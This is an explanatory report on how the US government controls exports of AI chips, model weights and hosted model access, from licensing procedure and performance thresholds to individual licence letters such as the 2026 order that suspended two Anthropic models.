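# How governments restrict exports of AI models and chips, and what a public suspension signals

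## What can be controlled: chips, model weights and access to hosted models

On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off two of the most capable AI models on the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as requiring a government licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans.

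Lutnick was using an export control, a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to foreign persons, without government permission. The U.S. State Department controls exports of weapons, and the Treasury administers sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes these regulations.

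Export controls on AI began with hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has tightened its controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models. Rozenshtein counts the June letter as the first time the government enforced export controls to govern access to a finished model.

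### What counts as an export

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the terms in Lutnick's letter. An *export* is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, so a crate of chips flown to Rotterdam and a file emailed to Toronto both count. A *reexport* is a movement from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore resells American chips to a buyer in India. A *transfer (in-country)* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when a data-centre owner in Malaysia sells its American servers to another Malaysian firm.

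A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa has exported them to Brazil. "Release" means letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or sharing either in speech or writing.

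BIS claims jurisdiction over everything located in the United States, over American-made items wherever they are, and over some foreign-made products that contain enough American content or come directly from American technology. Most of these items need no licence. BIS has to impose that requirement separately, usually by naming an item on its control list. The regulations do not cover published information or published software, with narrow exceptions for encryption. This exclusion matters a great deal for models whose developers put the weights on the internet.

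A licence requirement only obliges exporters to ask for permission. How close it comes to a ban depends on the licence review policy, which states how officials will judge applications. In January 2026, for example, BIS (2026) moved certain commercially available chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence after the change, but they now had a realistic chance of getting one.

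### One application, from filing to answer

Since 19 November 2026, American server makers have needed a licence to sell advanced AI servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre, but not to one with an American parent company. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives officials 90 calendar days from the day BIS enters an application in its system to settle the case or refer it to the President.

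In the first 9 days, BIS checks that the maker has classified the servers correctly, asks for anything missing, and either decides alone or refers the case to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law behind them. BIS treats a department that sends no recommendation as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has 5 days to go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. The department then has 5 days to appeal to a review board under the Commerce Secretary, which has 11 days to decide, and a final 5 days after that decision to appeal to the President. These stages total 90 days.

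In practice, a decision can take longer than that limit because BIS does not count the time it spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions, checking through government channels that the buyer is genuine, obtaining assurances from the buyer's government, or consulting other governments where an agreement requires it.

An approved licence covers only the items, parties and uses in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and generally lasts four years. BIS may attach conditions, such as reporting duties, for which the exporter is responsible. It may also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order a shipment already under way to turn back.

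If BIS decides to deny a license, it must send the applicant an "intent to deny" letter within 5 days. The letter must give the legal basis, the specific considerations so far as national security permits, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS announces that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

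An exporter may also get no answer to a licence application. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported a backlog after officials put applications on hold in February 2025. An exporter left waiting has no refusal to appeal, and the regulations do not treat an overdue application as approved.

These procedures protect a company applying for a licence, but far fewer of them apply to the decision to require one. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that Lutnick's June letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported. BIS also does not always write its own rules. When it released new controls on remote use of chips in November 2026, BIS (2026) described them as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National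 Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the phrase as a sign of a split inside the government over whether to issue them.

### Chips

A government that wants to keep advanced AI from someone abroad can restrict chips, model weights or the use of a model hosted at home. Existing export controls suit chips best because chips are physical objects that officials can count. BIS specifies a quantity and a dollar value in licences for goods, but not in those for software and technology. Control weakens after delivery, when a buyer can resell the chips or pass them on. BIS cited the risk of such diversion when it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026.

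A foreign company can also use a chip without receiving it, by renting time on a machine in someone else's data centre. BIS left this alone for years, having reasoned in a 2009 advisory opinion that a firm providing computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, so the service lies outside the regulations. The November 2026 rule restricts rented computing by regulating the hardware. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre that already owns the chips starts serving such customers above that amount, BIS counts the change as a transfer (in-country), because the definition covers a change of end use even when no chip moves.

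BIS says this brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. WilmerHale doubts the legal basis. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not enacted it. If BIS needed the bill, it is hard to see how the agency can do all the same things without it.

### Model weights

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Sending them abroad means transmitting a file out of the country. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control among the parts of an AI system, since they are the technology itself.

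Model weights are also the item a government has most reason not to release by mistake. BIS can have a shipment turned back, but it cannot delete copies from a stranger's hard drive, and revoking a licence stops only future transfers. Controlling weights therefore depends on controlling who can get a readable copy, and the regulations treat encrypted storage differently from export. A company may keep controlled technology on a foreign server without exporting it, provided that the file is unclassified and encrypted end to end to a set standard, that no third party has the means to decrypt it, and that the company does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country.

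In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The requirement did not apply to open-weight models, which anyone may download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the category for weights, numbered 4E091, in November 2026. It also removed the companion provision on weights produced abroad with controlled American hardware (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The US control list no longer names model weights, but BIS keeps jurisdiction over unlisted items that have not been published and can still impose a licence requirement on them by letter.

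A control on weights alone would have little effect on the public, because ordinary users of a commercial model never receive them. It would affect the developer's staff. Under the deemed-export rule, engineers who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents would need licences to work with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that a company may need these engineers to fix the fault that worried the government.

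### Hosted access

Most people use the leading models over the internet, sending questions and receiving answers while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The provider can end or restore that access in minutes with a change on its own machines. In June, Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and withdrew both models within hours.

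Hosted access is the easiest of these to stop in practice but the hardest to classify in law as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who queries Fable 5 sees its answer but not its weights or source code. The 2009 opinion on computing services supports the same reading. So does the House of Representatives' passage of the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would have had little point if existing law already covered remote use.

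The government's best reply is that some of a model's answers may themselves be exports. The EAR's definition of "technology" includes information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. Rozenshtein argues that when a model gives a foreign user working instructions for such a tool, that answer is arguably an export. This argument justifies controlling certain outputs. To justify banning all foreign use, the government must also show that the provider's filters cannot block the dangerous outputs, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed. The June order thus had a plausible legal basis, but a weak one for banning every kind of foreign use.

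### Two kinds of suspension, and four instruments

News reports use "suspension" for two acts with opposite effects on trade. A *suspension of supply* stops existing exports or access, as the order of 12 June did. A *suspension of a control* pauses a restriction without repealing it, so exports continue. In November 2025, BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the pause to 10 January 2027. A suspended control returns automatically on the expiry date unless officials act again. The controls in the June order would instead need a new order to return, because Lutnick wrote that they "are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

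Governments restrict supply through four instruments. A published rule changes the regulations for every exporter at once. An is-informed letter, which Lutnick used in June, imposes a BIS licence requirement on one company immediately and without publication. An informal hold is a stop or delay that officials obtain without a legal order, by request, by pressure or by leaving applications unprocessed. An embargo is a ban, or a near-automatic refusal of licences, that covers a whole country or class of goods.

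## Licensing by published rule

In a published rule, BIS describes an item by technical measurements, names the destinations and buyers for which the item needs a licence, and states how officials will review applications.

The chip rule that took effect in November 2023 requires a license to export chips above a set level of performance to some 40 countries, among them China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It also covers sales to any company, wherever it operates, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Under the review policy set out in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), an application to sell to a Vietnamese university started with a presumption of approval, while an application to sell the same chips to a company in Shanghai, or to that company's subsidiary in Singapore,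 started with a presumption of denial.

BIS can change one part of a published rule without changing the rest, as it did in January 2026 when it relaxed only the review policy for certain chips going to China.

### Comment after the fact

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, collect comments and consider them before a final rule takes effect. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS from those steps and from the usual delay between a rule's publication and its effective date. The exemption makes sense for goods that buyers can stockpile, such as chips, because Chinese companies could otherwise order them while BIS took comments on a proposed ban.

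BIS usually issues an interim final rule, which binds exporters from a stated date while the agency takes comments and may revise the text in response. The timing affects how much comments can matter. BIS allowed 120 days for comment on the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and did not require compliance until that period ended. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect on the day of publication, and its comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The January 2026 rule on chips for China was a final rule with no comment period.

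### How BIS measures a chip

The October 2022 rule restricted sales of advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. BIS identified a chip by its computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and kept selling to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route when it took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped connection speed as a test and added performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not get the same result from a larger number of smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, and BIS restricted that chip in a 2025 letter to the company.

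Computing power in these rules means total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words, which amounts to this:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Training and running an AI model consist largely of these steps. The 2 in the formula counts each one as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Multiplying by it puts speeds at different bit lengths on one scale, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

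Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models, can perform up to about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832.

The remote-access rule uses a threshold of more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them, or about 95 standard servers, to cross the threshold. National Law Review estimates that it takes fewer of the newer chips.

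| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

TPP leaves out memory. The H200 scores the same as the H100 although it moves data to and from memory much faster, which matters a great deal for running large models. BIS added a separate limit on memory speed when it wrote its rule for the H200.

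### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Earlier rules had required licences for exports to listed countries and to companies based in the most restricted of them. The new rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country.

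In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that every export of an advanced model, or of the means to make one, carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country. It pointed to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. But BIS also wanted foreign companies to have enough chips to find good uses for AI, and expected American developers to need large clusters abroad. It therefore wrote a license requirement that covered everyone, with exceptions for buyers it trusted.

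The exceptions divided countries into tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. About 120 countries faced caps. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not get the chips. Small buyers did not need a licence, since a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without one. The White House described that limit as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, and it works out to 1,699 H100s.

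The rule controlled the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a cluster of 10,000 would need about 117 days at full speed to reach the threshold, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its peak for months. BIS chose to control weights because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or easier to reproduce, whereas new weights require another training run. It wanted developers to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security.

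Under the exemption for published weights, a developer needed permission to send its weights privately to a company in Brazil, but could post the same file online for anyone to download, including a military laboratory in China. The exemption is easier to defend as a recognition of the limits on what BIS can enforce once a file is public.

### Eighteen months unenforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it.

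According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement rule "in the future" and told its enforcement officials not to enforce the existing rule in the meantime.

The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations throughout this eighteen-month interim. This confused exporters, because the rule had also moved older requirements from one section of the regulations to another. One of these was the 2023 requirement for a licence to supply overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that exporters asked BIS whether this requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, which meant that a company that had assumed otherwise could have been breaking the law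 for a year.

In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release with the announcement was itself a rule. Agencies have to submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them.

BIS drafted a replacement rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". On 26 February 2026 it sent the rule to the White House office that reviews significant regulations, and on 13 March the office announced that BIS had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described its plan as a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology securely.

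The formal repeal came with the remote-access rule on 19 November 2026. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the weights control and most of the exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one exception for chip manufacturing and its claim to worldwide jurisdiction over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

For models, this leaves letters to individual companies and BIS's general restrictions on exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Those restrictions also cover items that are not on the control list, such as closed weights. When Lutnick sent his June letter to Anthropic, the weights control was still in the regulations but was not being enforced. Enforcing it would not have had the same effect as the letter, because the control covered transfers of the weights but not hosted access.

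Published rules now affect models mostly through the chips that train them. Anyone selling H200s to a Chinese cloud company, for example, must verify that the company will not pass weights trained on those chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

### H200s for China

That condition comes from BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, while Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is over the limit. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so chipmakers can't respond in the usual way, by designing a new chip just below the threshold.

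The change also covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A distributor in Singapore that wants to resell H200s to a Chinese company still faces a presumption of denial, as does an American exporter selling to a Chinese company's data centre in Europe.

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and the sale will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
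- Total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received, measured in TPP.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer will screen its own customers to keep such users from renting them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sampling if it chooses, to confirm the chips' performance.

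The exporter must also describe security at the buyer's site and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An application without the certifications is again reviewed under a presumption of denial. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, the cap would let it send up to 500,000 to China.

The testing requirement connects the rule to a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that, in parallel with the rule, the government raised tariffs to 25% on chips with the same performance thresholds. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, so a shipment for China must first enter the United States for testing, where it can incur the tariff. This gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it had previously refused on security grounds. BIS justified the rule as protecting American leadership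 in AI, and expected it to add about 100 licence applications a year.

### The remote-access rule

The January rule dealt with chips going to China, but Chinese companies could also rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review describes new data centres across Southeast Asia built to serve them. BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre's computing power for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau exceeds or will exceed 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS counts separate sites together if a network joins them into a single pool of computing power. It also counts indirect use, so a Japanese start-up that rents chips in Osaka to train a model for a Chinese company is using them "for" that company. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

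WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. At 16-bit precision, chips totalling 12,000,000 TPP would take a little over four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's cutoff for a frontier model. A data centre can therefore exceed the limit with far too little computing power to train a frontier model in a useful time. The low threshold does make it harder for a Chinese developer to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, and it also covers data centres that run finished models for many users.

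BIS exempted systems that only rank, filter or suggest products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. For example, a Chinese online shop can rent any number of chips in Tokyo to choose which shoes to show customers, but not to run a sales chatbot.

The rule also does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because it regulates only exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. National Law Review points out that a Chinese company could still rent computing power from an American data centre without triggering it.

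#### Knowing the customer's customers

A supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement by not asking about a data centre's customers. It must obtain the data centre's own checks on them, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

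National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers shipping without a licence must warn recipients that they need BIS's permission if they later switch to serving restricted customers above the threshold. This leaves much of the enforcement to companies. Server makers will ask cloud providers for customer lists that the providers normally guard closely, and may find it hard to detect a false list from a determined buyer.

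BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" based in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered cases where such a company rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company renting 300 of the 500 H100s in a small Thai data centre would meet that test, although the whole site has less than 8 million TPP. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and the companies have a reasonable complaint, because BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations.

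#### Newly covered countries, and the Emirates

Exporters of advanced chips already needed a licence for roughly 40 countries, and BIS added the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies in the five new countries are exempt only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

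In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of two higher-risk country groups and into a favoured one, citing the country's military partnership with the United States. Advanced chips still need a licence unless every recipient is on an approved list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The list includes Emirati government agencies and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), but not Anthropic. BIS approved the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 for only 270 days, until 6 April 2027, unless it acts before then, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*.

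#### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The regulations also give officials 90 days to decide an application, and that period pauses whenever BIS is waiting for information. A data centre that applied on the first day could therefore still be waiting for a decision at the deadline.

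The penalty is also unclear. Under the rule, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, those that continue without a licence risk "future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS neither identifies which existing prohibition the licence would lift nor defines "significant", although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold.

### Strengths and weaknesses

The best argument for published rules is that companies can read them before they act. A server maker in Texas, Nvidia, a data-centre owner in Bangkok and a bank deciding whether to finance the data centre can all read the same text. Within days of the remote-access rule's release, lawyers had worked out how many chips would cross the threshold and which terms were undefined. BIS has until January to collect such criticisms and can correct the text in response.

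Recent practice weakens this argument. In 2025, exporters could not tell from the published Diffusion Rule which parts still applied, because BIS had set the rule aside by press release. The published text of the 2023 rule also did not make clear to data centres that BIS would treat rented computing as it now does. BIS issued the H200 rule without a comment period, and the comment period on the remote-access rule will close less than a month before the deadline for existing data centres.

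Rules also take longer to reach exporters when officials disagree or keep changing course. BIS restricted sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in 2023 but took three more years to write a clear rule on renting. The withdrawn draft and the Treasury's role in writing the final text suggest the government had trouble settling its policy. ECRA exempts BIS from comment procedures, so they did not cause the delay.

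Thresholds give companies something definite to design around. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips after 2022, and cloud companies offered rentals after 2023. Both responses were lawful, at least as the companies understood the rules. BIS has since written limits that are harder to avoid, by counting linked sites together and by requiring that chips for China already be on sale in the United States. These limits take more work to check than a chip's performance does. An official can look up an H200's TPP, but has to investigate to confirm who ultimately controls a Malaysian data centre's customers.

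The newest rules therefore depend the most on BIS's staff, because officials have to examine each buyer, its security and its remote users case by case. BIS had already let a backlog build up in 2025 when it put applications on hold. If it processes the new applications slowly, the remote-access rule could effectively ban sales that BIS would have approved.

The remote-access rule also lets BIS bypass publication by sending is-informed letters about exports that officials think may end up in a restricted data centre.

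## Licence letters sent to one company

The is-informed letter gets its name from the regulations, which require an exporter to have a licence once BIS has "informed" it that it needs one. The letter does not change the rules for other exporters.

### How a letter works

Letters can cover some sales that the rules on military buyers miss. Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a company exporting certain listed goods to China needs a licence if it knows that they are for military use. If a chipmaker sells to a cloud company in Shanghai without knowing who will use the chips, this rule does not apply. But BIS can notify the chipmaker by letter that particular sales carry an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China, Russia or five other countries, and the chipmaker then needs a licence regardless of what it knows.

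This power covers any item under BIS's jurisdiction, even one not on the control list. Officials have to find a risk of diversion but don't have to show that any has happened, and the regulation gives no test for when a risk becomes unacceptable. BIS has a similar power, which Lutnick invoked against Anthropic in June 2026, over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers exports that might end up in supercomputers or advanced chip factories in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

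Under the military and supercomputer provisions, only BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give the notice. The notice may be oral, but a written one must follow within two working days.

According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of guidance that BIS published in July 2024, each licence letter lists the items or activities that need a licence, the policy BIS will apply to applications, and how to apply. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. BIS also sends "red flag" letters to warn an exporter that a customer may have illegally passed on the exporter's goods. An exporter can resolve a red flag by investigating the customer, but an investigation does not remove a licence requirement.

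According to the law firm Venable (2024), the review policy in a letter can range from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. The regulations already presume denial for most exports with a Chinese military end use, so a letter on that ground comes close to a ban.

BIS treats a breach of a letter like any other unlicensed export. When it restricted ethane shipments to China in 2025, exporters risked penalties of up to twice the value of a cargo, Maritime Professional reported in *US Allows Ethane to be Shipped to China, But Not Unloaded*. Total fines can be much larger. *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) announced a fine for sales to blacklisted Chinese buyers, in a case separate from the letter Cadence received that year.

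BIS can end the requirement by sending another letter. It can also narrow the requirement, grant licences while leaving it in place, or replace it with a published rule.

### How the public finds out

The regulations let BIS notify exporters individually or through the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If BIS notifies a company individually, it does not have to tell anyone else, so the public usually learns of a letter from the company. Nvidia told investors about its 2022 letter after five days and its 2025 letter after six. The pipeline company Enterprise Products Partners (2025) attached a BIS letter to a securities filing, but most companies only describe or quote theirs.

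The public record of these letters is incomplete. A listed company that loses a large market risks misleading its shareholders if it says nothing, but a private company, or one with few sales in the affected country, can stay silent. So nobody outside the government can say how many letters BIS has sent. Competitors and customers also depend on the recipient's account of the terms, which may leave out the licence review policy or the reasons for the restriction.

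### Nvidia and AMD, 2022

On 26 August 2022, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* reproduces the company's filing. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD, its main American rival, faced a similar restriction. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced Nvidia's letter to the military end-use provision and noted that BIS rarely used such letters.

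The restriction also threatened Nvidia's development of the H100. Within days the government authorised the exports Nvidia needed to finish the chip, and let the company support American customers of the A100 until March 2023, according to a later filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

On 7 October, six weeks after the letter, BIS (2022) published a rule on advanced chips that bound every exporter. The letters had worked as an early, private version of that rule, and they lost most of their importance once it appeared.

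BIS did much the same in 2023. That July, officials told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. In October BIS published a rule covering many of the same countries. By then BIS was sending letters more often to restrict new technologies before its rules covered them, a trade lawyer told a defence conference (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). Some letters covered items that had not needed a licence before.

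### Nvidia's H20, 2025

On 9 April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, to other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies based in any of them. Nvidia had built the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

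The 2023 rule did not test memory speed or connection speed. BIS used the letter to close this gap without rewriting the rule. The letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched it on either speed or a combination of the two, so Nvidia could not avoid the requirement by selling a slightly different chip with the same strengths.

There was some evidence for the stated risk. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a policy group which wrote that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, was already running H20s at a site for training a large model. The group thought this probably broke existing controls on supercomputers. If the group was right, BIS already had a rule against that use. With the letter, BIS no longer had to prove what Nvidia knew about a customer's plans.

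The letter stopped Nvidia from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, after it had already sold $4.6 billion, according to its quarterly results (Nvidia, 2025). The company also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

#### The reversal and the 15% payment

The restriction was meant to last for the indefinite future, but about three months later, in July 2025, Nvidia announced that it would resume sales after getting approval from the White House. Weeks later, after President Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, Egypt Independent reported.

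Officials began reviewing applications in late July, and a few Chinese customers had licences by late August. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had still shipped nothing under them. Kress said that the government expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, Fortune (2025) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to a second Fortune report (2025).

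In a filing quoted in that report, Nvidia warned that any such request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. The legal worry was reasonable, because ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application and the government never set out a legal basis for the payment. The government later took a share more formally, through the tariff on H200s.

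Sales did not recover. Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities, which discouraged buyers. In its quarterly report of May 2026, Nvidia wrote that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. In the quarter to April 2026 it shipped no data-centre chips from the H20's Hopper generation to China, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. In the following quarter, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia (2026).

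Those figures include the H200, for which Nvidia also has licences, so the American restriction cannot be the only cause. BIS can reverse its own decision, but it cannot make Chinese customers return or make the Chinese government let them.

### Chip-design software, 2025

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and test a chip before a factory makes it. On 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence, one of the three main suppliers, that it needed a licence to provide two classes of this software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user elsewhere. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use, according to Cadence's filing, which TipRanks reproduced. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The third supplier, Siemens, confirmed that BIS had contacted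 it too.

Chinese companies could keep using software already installed on their own computers, but the suppliers could not send them updates or fixes. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), called the letters a novel use of the tool, because BIS had traditionally named particular buyers and now treated all of China as a diversion risk. That seems overstated, since Nvidia's 2022 letter already covered all exports of its best chips to China and Russia. The firm also predicted that the administration might withdraw the letters if relations with China improved, as it later did.

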